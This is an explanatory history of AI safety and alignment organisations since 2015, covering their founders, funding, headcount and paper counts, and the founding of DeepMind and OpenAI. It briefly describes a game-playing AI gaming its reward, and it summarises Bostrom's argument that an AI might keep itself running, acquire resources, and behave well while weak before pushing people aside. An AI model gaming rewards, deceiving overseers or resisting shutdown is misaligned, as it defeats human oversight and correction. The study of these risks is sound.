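# The growth of AI safety and alignment labs since 2015, and why they were founded

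## What counts as an AI safety lab, and what existed before 2015?

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals nobody intended. At the start of 2015, a few dozen people did this work, most of them at small institutes funded largely by donations. By 2026, the large AI companies employ safety teams, several governments run institutes that test AI models, dozens of independent organisations research AI safety, and some single grants exceed $100 million.

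Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. An experiment from 2016 shows why this is hard. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted the boat to finish the race, but they rewarded the program for its score, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles, catching fire and ramming other boats, and never finished the race, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players. The software worked correctly, but the researchers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. Alignment researchers fear the same mistake in far more powerful systems.

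### Four kinds of organisation

People use the phrase "AI safety lab" loosely, for groups that differ in who employs their researchers and what else that employer does.

A safety team is a named group inside an AI company whose main job is safety or alignment. Google DeepMind, which began in 2010 as the London start-up DeepMind, had a small one by the end of 2016. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of budgets by AI Impacts, put its size at the equivalent of three or four people working full time. A safety-motivated developer is a company that builds advanced AI and gives safety as a reason for its founding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. Dario and Daniela Amodei started it in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

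Redwood Research, a California nonprofit that began to grow quickly in the same year, is an independent safety organisation, meaning that it works mainly on safety and is not part of a company that trains the most capable models. Safety organisations can also be part of universities or commercial firms. Government institutes came last. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) discusses this change alongside a similar renaming in the United States.

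Estimates of the field's size depend on which of these organizations they include, and how much of each. An estimate could include all of Anthropic's employees, since the founders gave safety as a reason for starting the company, or only those whose job is safety research. That choice can change the total more than adding or removing a dozen small nonprofits.

AI Impacts counted only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It excluded computer scientists who studied ways to verify or audit software for other reasons, and anyone working on near-term AI policy. Even under this narrow definition, spending is an unreliable measure of the field. AI Impacts assumed that each industry researcher cost an employer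 $300,000 a year, so a lightly funded researcher who left a nonprofit for OpenAI could add roughly ten times as much to the field's measured spending as before while doing the same work.

### The institutes before 2015

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the oldest of the early institutes, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000. Its successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, now says the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute turned to alignment. The mission statements in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* suggest a less sharp change. In 2000 the stated purpose was already to create a "Friendly"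 self-improving AI. The 2013 statement, from the year the institute took its present name, was about ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, but it still included the option of building such an intelligence "as necessary".

The institute had little money for most of its first decade. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched up to $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and another donor matched up to $125,000. In 2009, staff discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports $1,237,557 in contributions for 2014, about $250,000 of it from the Thiel Foundation. The institute had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015.

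MIRI's leaders grew pessimistic about its research programme around 2020, moved the organisation towards public communication and policy, and now argue that the world should stop AI development until someone solves alignment. Donors have continued to support it. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025) put that year's spending at about $7.1 million, nearly six times what the institute raised in 2014. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the December 2025 drive raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, and that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million.

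The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with funding from James Martin, who had endowed a school at the university for research on the coming century. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the first grant was enough for a few people for three years. The fullest record, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), is by Anders Sandberg, one of the earliest hires. He reports that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in those years, and received about £1.3 million from Martin's school for 2006 to 2012, or around £200,000 a year. On its first website, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

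Much of FHI's early work was not on AI safety. It studied the ethics of human enhancement on a European Union grant, and later the flaws in insurers' catastrophe models with money from the reinsurer Amlin. Amlin supplied a fifth of FHI's funding up to 2016. Sandberg admits that the staff sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

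FHI later had enough money. The large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave it £13.3 million in 2018, and its staff reached about 40 shortly before the pandemic. But Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg says faculty bureaucracy suffocated it. He was not a neutral party, though he concedes that FHI neglected university politics and misjudged how its messages would be received. The best support for his account is that a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. FHI's AI governance team, by then its largest, had left the university in 2021 and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

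The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge began with a conversation about global catastrophes between Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price in a Copenhagen cab (CSER, 2021). They brought in the cosmologist Martin Rees and announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Nine months later, its acting manager was still on part-time loan from FHI. He reported in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* that a seed donation from Tallinn was paying for lectures, workshops and the writing of grant applications. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes the goal as applying a small fraction of the university's intellectual resources to the safe use of technology and the survival of the species. AI was, and still is, one of several dangers CSER studies. At the start of 2025,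 the centre listed at least 17 full-time staff, including administrators.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna. It now aims to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. Volunteers ran FLI at first, but it has grown to more than 35 full-time staff, according to a note beneath Galef's *AI Conference* (2015). It has also become a funder, and its support paid for a five-year post for CSER's current director, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*.

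The four institutes' people and funders overlapped so much that it is a stretch to count them as four independent judgements about AI. Tallinn helped found two and gave money to a third, and FHI lent CSER its first manager. Very little of their work was research on AI. AI Impacts estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at FHI and MIRI.

### What Bostrom argued

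The most influential work funded by that small budget was Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), which many founders of later organisations cite. In 2009 he began to write about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI grew into this book. Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. Machines will probably come to match people at most intellectual work, and the passage from there to far beyond may be quick. A system that is good at AI research could design a better system, which could design a better one again. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965.
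2. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Almost any level of ability could go with almost any final goal, a claim that Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. His best-known illustration, from a 2003 paper, is a machine that cares only about making paperclips.
3. Very different goals still favour some of the same means. A machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants to cure cancer both do better if they keep running, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. Steve Omohundro had made a version of this point in 2008, and Bostrom calls it instrumental convergence.
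4. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have both a motive and the means to push people aside. Tests might not reveal the danger, because a system that understood its position would behave well for as long as it was weak. People would have to solve the control problem beforehand, and might get only one try.

The argument that people will get only one try at building safe AI depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the point with Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to spread across many projects instead of leaping ahead in one. If Hanson is right, people can find and fix mistakes as they go, and the argument is much weaker.

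The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it looks. It is only a claim that a brilliant machine *could* have a terrible goal, and doesn't cover how likely ordinary training is to produce one. To fill that gap, Bostrom argues that human values are complicated and hard to write down, and that most goals simple enough to write down easily would be disastrous. Critics now answer that language models learn a great deal about what people want from reading text, so nobody has to write it all down. This answers only part of his argument, because Bostrom had allowed that a superintelligence might understand perfectly well what its makers meant, and worried that it would have no reason to care.

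Whatever its weaknesses, the argument gave people a reason to start working on the problem before any dangerous system existed, and it gave the institutes a case they could present to outsiders. MIRI called the book the best available summary of the problem the institute existed to solve. Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success.

### Puerto Rico and the first grants

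The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, with no press, and nobody was allowed to share a speaker's words without permission. People from the AI industry helped organise the conference. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists among the organisers all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author on the standard AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk funded the event.

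Superintelligence took up one session of the programme, under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Elon Musk. Other sessions dealt with jobs, the law and when human-level AI might arrive. *Korbel professor attends innovative conference*, from the Josef Korbel School of International Studies, reports that Heather Roff Perkins, a scholar of autonomous weapons who spoke there, came away with the fairly moderate message that AI brings many benefits, but people have to weigh them against how much power they hand over. The group photograph includes Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI that December, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021.

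Nearly everyone present signed an open letter in favour of research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and the letter endorsed a longer document of research priorities. Thousands more signed later, including Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter did not call for a halt or a slowdown, and researchers could sign it without accepting any of Bostrom's four steps, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people feared extinction. Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of its own year, says that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference. This is an organiser's claim, but it fits MIRI's experience. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, credits the conference and Bostrom's book with fuelling the interest that led MIRI to speed up its hiring plans.

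Musk then pledged $10 million to FLI for research grants, more than five times what the whole field had spent in 2014. FLI received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July 2015 announced awards to 37 teams. The awards totaled about $7 million and were funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy. The average was roughly $190,000 a team, enough for a modest university project but far too little to start an institute. The recipients included established academics such as Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society. Sandberg reports that researchers at FHI, an existing institute, received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total.

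AI Impacts assumed that the teams spent none of their grant money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because universities take months to release funds. The grants led to a range of small technical projects from 2016 onwards. But on these figures they did not contribute to the doubling of the field's spending in 2015, which came mostly from growth at MIRI and from the first researchers inside companies to take up the subject.

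## How much has the field grown?

The best-known estimate of the number of people working on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. The number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences grew much faster, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. The field has clearly grown a lot, but the headcount is imprecise even for a rounded figure, and most of the new papers come from people it doesn't count.

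### Counting people

The headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post that updates the same author's 2022 estimate. To find organisations, the author used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and drew on data from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. The author then estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each organisation devotes to safety, where one FTE is one person working full time or two working half time. These estimates, which the author describes as intuitive guesses, were based on the organisations' websites, staff pages, LinkedIn and published research.

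The post counts technical and non-technical work separately. Technical work is research on AI systems themselves, such as interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Non-technical work includes policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the author estimated 300 technical FTEs and 100 non-technical ones. The estimates for 2025 are about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

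The post exists in two versions, and the figures below come from the revised one. The original gave 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. A reader then noticed that the technical table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and the author replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. The revised post gives 629 technical FTEs, 604 of them at active organisations, and 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs. Its tables don't fully match these totals. The technical table now has 69 rows, though the text still gives 70 organisations, and the non-technical table still lists the original 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

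Of the 66 active technical organisations in the table, 38 have five or fewer full-time-equivalent staff, and two of those are individual researchers. The six largest employ about a third of the total staff. The largest is Britain's AI Security Institute with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40 and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, with 31.

The author fitted exponential curves to the technical data for 2010 to 2025, and found growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% a year in FTEs. Anything that grows at a steady annual rate r is (1 + r)^t times its starting size after t years. It has doubled when that factor reaches 2, so the doubling time is

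T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

At these growth rates, the number of organisations doubles about every 3.2 years (0.693 / 0.215) and the number of FTEs about every 3.6 years (0.693 / 0.191). Over ten years, the number of organisations would grow by a factor of 8.6 and FTEs by a factor of 6.7.

### How far to trust the count

The 21% rate reflects organisations' founding dates more than their hiring. The author had only one staff figure for each organisation and assumed its size had not changed since its founding. As a result, the curve shows 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, though AI Impacts found only three or four there in 2016. It also shows ten technical researchers at MIRI in 2010, four years before the institute had even two.

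The rows for organisations that existed by 2015 add up to 56 FTEs. One reader who remembered the field then thought it had at most 30, and the author agreed that the model's figure was too high. If the field started from 30, technical staff have grown about twentyfold in ten years, or 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The fitted rate is therefore probably too low for the decade as a whole.

The headline numbers for the years since 2022 probably err in the other direction. The 2025 tables include many organisations that already existed in 2022, so it is easy to calculate a 2022 total using the 2025 method.

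| | 2022, as estimated at the time | 2022, from the 2025 tables | 2025, from the same tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 386 | 604 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 294 | 489 |
| Total | 400 | 680 | 1,093 |

The original estimates imply that the field grew by a factor of 2.7 in three years, while the 2025 tables imply a factor of 1.6. The 1.6 figure is likely too low because it leaves out all hiring by organisations that already existed in 2022, and the 2.7 figure counts organisations that the author missed in 2022 as new. The true figure is probably in between.

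The gap is widest for non-technical work. The post gives its growth rate as about 30% a year, which would turn 100 people into 220 after three years, not 500. Much of the apparent fivefold increase must therefore come from a longer list or from higher estimates for organisations already on it. Google Scholar provides some separate evidence of fast growth, though. The author found 45 researchers using its "AI governance" tag in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025.

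The same problem affects the author's test of the earlier forecast. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and the author counted 604 (620 in the original version). The higher count is not clear evidence that growth sped up, because a more thorough search would also have raised it. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep going up, and suggested that the 2025 total might be too low by 50–100% for the same reason. That inference is weak because the author had also changed the method. The 2022 model started every organisation at one person and assumed linear growth, which gives lower numbers for the early years than the 2025 model does.

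One commenter thought the latest points on the graphs looked like the top of an S-curve, with growth levelling off. The author replied that the data stopped in September 2025, so that year was incomplete. The missing months explain only part of the drop in the table, from 15 technical organisations founded in 2024 to five in 2025, since nine months at the 2024 pace would have produced about 11. Young organisations are also harder to find, so it is too early to say that fewer people are starting them.

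A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, said it had about 18 FTEs rather than the 10 listed in the table. His more basic objection was that the post counts only people who work at AI safety organisations, a much smaller group than the people who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without calling it that or joining a safety organisation. The author agreed, and said the count would miss researchers who split their time between safety and other work.

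Other errors make the count too high. The non-technical table lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. A researcher there suggested that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of highly advanced AI, which would cut the figure to about six.

Chinese researchers are probably the largest group missing from the technical list. It includes one Chinese team, at Peking University, whose 10 FTEs are under 2% of the active total. *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier analysis by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, found Chinese authors on 12% of published AI safety articles and on 20% of the most-cited tenth. These figures may be too low, since the analysis omitted articles without an English title or abstract.

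### Safety staff at the frontier companies

The technical table is least reliable for the frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. It lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These 90 FTEs make up 15% of the active total. The author estimated the numbers from the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that work on safety full time.

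The headcounts published in 2026 cover only the companies, and they are higher. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of how many people focus on making AI safe. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI had two or three.

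This is a columnist's tally, and Mentat points out that Olson left "safety" undefined. The term could cover alignment research, testing models for weaknesses, moderating harmful content or policy work. Still, Olson's count of 373 is more than four times the 85 people that the 2025 table lists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Using Olson's count instead would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890 and the companies' share of it from 15% to more than 40%.

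The two counts differ most on OpenAI, with 15 people in one and about 200 in the other. Fifteen looks much too low given OpenAI's own description of its safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, included a survey that asked each company to name its technical safety teams and give their approximate size in full-time equivalents. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and work on preventing models from scheming against their developers. A total of 15 people would average fewer than two for each.

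OpenAI did not give the size of any of these teams, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their sizes. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a group that works on the immediate safety of its products. xAI did not return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The companies could resolve most of the uncertainty about their safety staff by answering the survey's question about team size.

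Their total headcounts are better known and have grown much faster than the safety field. The Information reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By February 2026 Anthropic had about 2,000, according to another column by Olson, excerpted in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). Anthropic's workforce doubled about every eight months over those three years, while the fitted doubling time for technical safety staff is 3.6 years. If the 2025 table is right that Anthropic had 40 safety researchers, they are about 2% of the company, though the two numbers are several months apart.

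Safety researchers make up a larger share of research staff than of total staff, because AI companies now employ many people who do no research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that sales-related jobs had risen from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. These figures cover job adverts rather than current staff, but they suggest that sales hiring alone would lower safety researchers' share of total staff. It would be better to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of researchers who work on making models more capable, but none of these sources has those figures.

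### Safety papers at the main conferences

Counting papers avoids having to decide which organisations belong to the field. The fullest count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four groups: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general work on capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

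| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers doubled about once a year. Some of that growth reflects the expansion of machine learning as a whole, since the conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019. But safety papers also rose about 25-fold as a share of accepted papers. That multiple is sensitive to a few classifier decisions because only nine safety papers were counted in 2019. The increase since 2023 is more reliable. The share rose more than fivefold in three years, from 1.5% to 8.3%, with the largest jump between 2023 and 2024.

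Other counts broadly agree. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered far more articles, also found fast growth, with an especially large jump in 2023, but concluded that safety was still a very small part of AI research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check the matches.

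Of the 6,442 papers Roytburg and Miller kept, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, such as bias and fairness, and 609 mixed the two. Purely safety papers were 2.8% of everything they examined, or 3.4% with the mixed ones. Counting ethics as part of AI safety would nearly double the size of the field in their data. The ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS count gives 3.2% for the same years. The match is partly luck, because the two studies cover different conferences, but it makes a gross error by either classifier less likely.

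A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts depends on how researchers present their work, which changes with fashion. *You should go to ML conferences*, a post from July 2024, estimates that about a third of ICML's best-paper winners were relevant to safety or alignment, and says that safety concerns partly motivated hundreds of papers. Some of those researchers will have changed what they study, but others may only have added a sentence about safety to work they would have done anyway, and the classifier could count both. The researchers who made the count also admit that the border between safety and neighbouring subjects such as truthfulness is fuzzy, and that they had no score for a paper's relevance to existential risk.

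The choice of conferences has the opposite effect, because it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The researchers therefore describe the count as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the safety field as a whole.

### Growth outside the safety organisations

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew 15-fold, while the number of technical safety staff at most roughly doubled. Dedicated safety researchers may have submitted more of their work to conferences, but that could hardly explain the gap. Most of the extra papers must have come from people who were not dedicated safety researchers.

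The conference study has direct evidence of this. It searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgment or only a passing mention. It found a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, and for 150 (16%) of the 954 papers with retrievable full text in 2026. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, while the number with no link found rose from 4 to 804.

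The fall from 56% to 16% looks more precise than it is, because the 56% comes from only five of nine papers. The totals for all years give a steadier comparison. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers had a link to the dedicated field. Before 2026 the figure was about 450 of 1,350, or a third, and in 2026 it was about a sixth. The researchers estimate that their search missed about 10% of links, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to 17% or 18%. A bigger worry is that the list may leave out new safety organisations, which would make the share seem to fall faster than it did.

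The list includes the AI companies' safety programmes as well as independent groups. Researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. The shift therefore reflects safety becoming a normal subject for academics and other machine-learning researchers with no formal tie to the field, not simply a move from nonprofits to companies.

Many people who write safety papers seem to work in the field only briefly. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers in their collection were all about safety, about 16 times the number of technical FTEs in the 2025 headcount. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper in the collection. The other 8,400 or so may include students starting a career in safety, but also people who contributed to a single project and moved on. Counting them all as members of the field would overstate its size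 at least as much as counting only the staff of safety organisations understates it.

The subjects of the conference papers also differ from the worries that led people to found the early institutes. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are about interpretability, 457 about training models to behave as intended, 298 about resistance to hostile inputs, and 286 about red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Most of the growth in mainstream machine learning has been in safety research of this kind, which also makes today's models work better and so is useful to a company that wants a reliable product, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. Only 34 papers are mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, and only nine are about control, the attempt to keep a system safe even if it is working against its developers. The conference figures understate the amount of research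 on those questions, because much of it appears in reports and blog posts.

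## Why were DeepMind and OpenAI founded with safety in mind?

The worries behind the early institutes also helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI. The founders of both companies took the danger seriously and badly wanted to build powerful AI, but they disagreed about how to do it safely. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought AI was most likely to be built safely by one strong team with no rivals. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI because they did not want that team to be Google's.

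OpenAI's early years are much better documented than DeepMind's. Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of the founders' emails and text messages public, and OpenAI published others in its defence. The fullest account of DeepMind's dealings with Google is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which draws on interviews with Hassabis and is harder to check.

### DeepMind and its safety board

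Shane Legg gave a lecture on superintelligence in 2009, a year before he founded DeepMind in London with Hassabis, a former games designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. The lecture is good evidence that Legg was thinking about the subject before he had a company to promote, but little evidence of the other two founders' views. Mallaby portrays Hassabis as a scientist above all, who wanted to understand reality better than Newton or Einstein had. Suleyman later pushed hardest of the three for outside oversight.

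Hassabis hoped to gather the best AI researchers into a single secluded team, like the Manhattan Project. A team without rivals can take as long as it needs to check its work, while competing teams each have to worry that stopping to check will let another finish first. The drawback is that the outcome then depends on who runs and owns the one team.

DeepMind soon needed more money than its founders could easily raise. By late 2012, Peter Thiel, who had invested in 2010 and also gave money to MIRI, was unwilling to invest more. Facebook offered more than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its founders sought a safety board as a term of the sale.

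The founders clearly did not just sell to the highest bidder, but Mallaby's account suggests that Google's computing power mattered most to Hassabis. Google also promised a safety board, but it would have to keep that promise after it owned the company, when the founders would have much less bargaining power.

The board's first meeting, held in August 2015 at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was a failure. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. Four months later Musk and Altman announced OpenAI, which Hoffman also backed. Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and then betrayed him.

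The dates support only part of that complaint. Musk had agreed to Altman's written plan for a rival laboratory on 24 June, weeks before the SpaceX meeting, so he could not have got the idea there. But this makes his conflict of interest worse, because he was helping to oversee DeepMind's safety while planning to compete with it.

DeepMind's leaders then tried to win stronger oversight, in an effort they called Project Mario. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, each company would have needed at least two of the independents to outvote the other, so Alphabet could no longer have directed DeepMind by itself, despite owning it.

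DeepMind's leaders also drew up a $5 billion plan to leave Google, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, guessed in early 2018 that DeepMind was spending about $500 million a year. If he was right, $5 billion would have lasted roughly ten years, though the figure he based his guess on left out computing costs. Google refused to give DeepMind its independence, and DeepMind stayed.

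Project Mario is better evidence of the founders' concern for safety than the 2009 lecture, because they risked a quarrel with their owner over it. They may also have wanted to regain control of the company, as founders who have sold one often do, and the proposed board would have given DeepMind's leaders more power as well as more supervision. But if they had only wanted independence, they would have had little reason to offer outsiders a third of the votes.

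### The plan for OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would get start-up-style pay. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

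Altman was proposing the same kind of project that Hassabis wanted, under different ownership. His argument did not address the risk that a second team, while it might keep Google from controlling AI alone, would give both teams a reason to hurry. OpenAI's founders later recognised this problem in their April 2018 Charter. They worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared their values and came close to success before they did. In practice, the leading project at the time was DeepMind, and they had founded OpenAI because they did not trust it.

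Musk had a personal reason for distrust. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI came about because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for caring more about humanity's survival than AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fortune (2026) also reports that he traced OpenAI's origins to that insult. The story is convenient for Musk because it makes him the defender of humanity and leaves out his failed attempt to buy DeepMind a year before.

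Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June, which The Verge summarises in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the court exhibits. The laboratory's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive Y Combinator stock, so that their wealth did not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

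In October, Altman suggested a Safety Board, starting with himself and Musk, that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. By 20 November he had given this role to the main board, and he planned to write into the bylaws that staff needed its consent to release technology that might endanger humanity. The board's first members would be Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher they were hiring from Google. DeepMind had wanted outsiders to supervise the people building AI, but under Altman's plan the founders would mostly supervise themselves, though he meant to add two outside members later.

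OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to generate a financial return. Musk wrote the first draft of the announcement's opening and told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talented people. Neither his draft nor Altman's revision contains the word "safety". In both versions, they wrote about spreading the benefits of AI and keeping its power out of the hands of a few.

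The founders described the danger more strongly in private than in public. The Verge reports that in November Musk told Altman he would give the project time he owed to SpaceX and Tesla because he believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, and "action should follow belief". If safety had been only a sales pitch, the founders would have sounded more alarmed in the press release than in their emails.

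The founders were less candid about openness. The public took the name OpenAI to mean that the company would share its research. Three weeks after the launch, Hassabis wrote to Musk that publishing AI code would not magically make AI safe and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. In a reply that Musk agreed with, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that everyone would share in the benefits but not necessarily in the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment.

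Calling this a secret plan to deceive would be unfair, because Altman had already left open how much work to publish in his June proposal, and in March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, prepared an answer for the magazine *Wired* saying that OpenAI might one day hold back dangerous technology. But the exchange weakens Musk's later complaint that OpenAI abandoned its founding principles by becoming less open.

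Some researchers gave up a great deal of money to join OpenAI. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff large counter-offers, OpenAI raised the founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. But those who joined also got stock in Y Combinator's start-ups and the chance to work with some of the best researchers in the field, so their sacrifice doesn't prove that they were worried about safety.

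### The billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI announced at its launch that its backers had committed $1 billion. Brockman's draft had used $100 million, but Musk wrote on 22 November that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion, said the commitment was real and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

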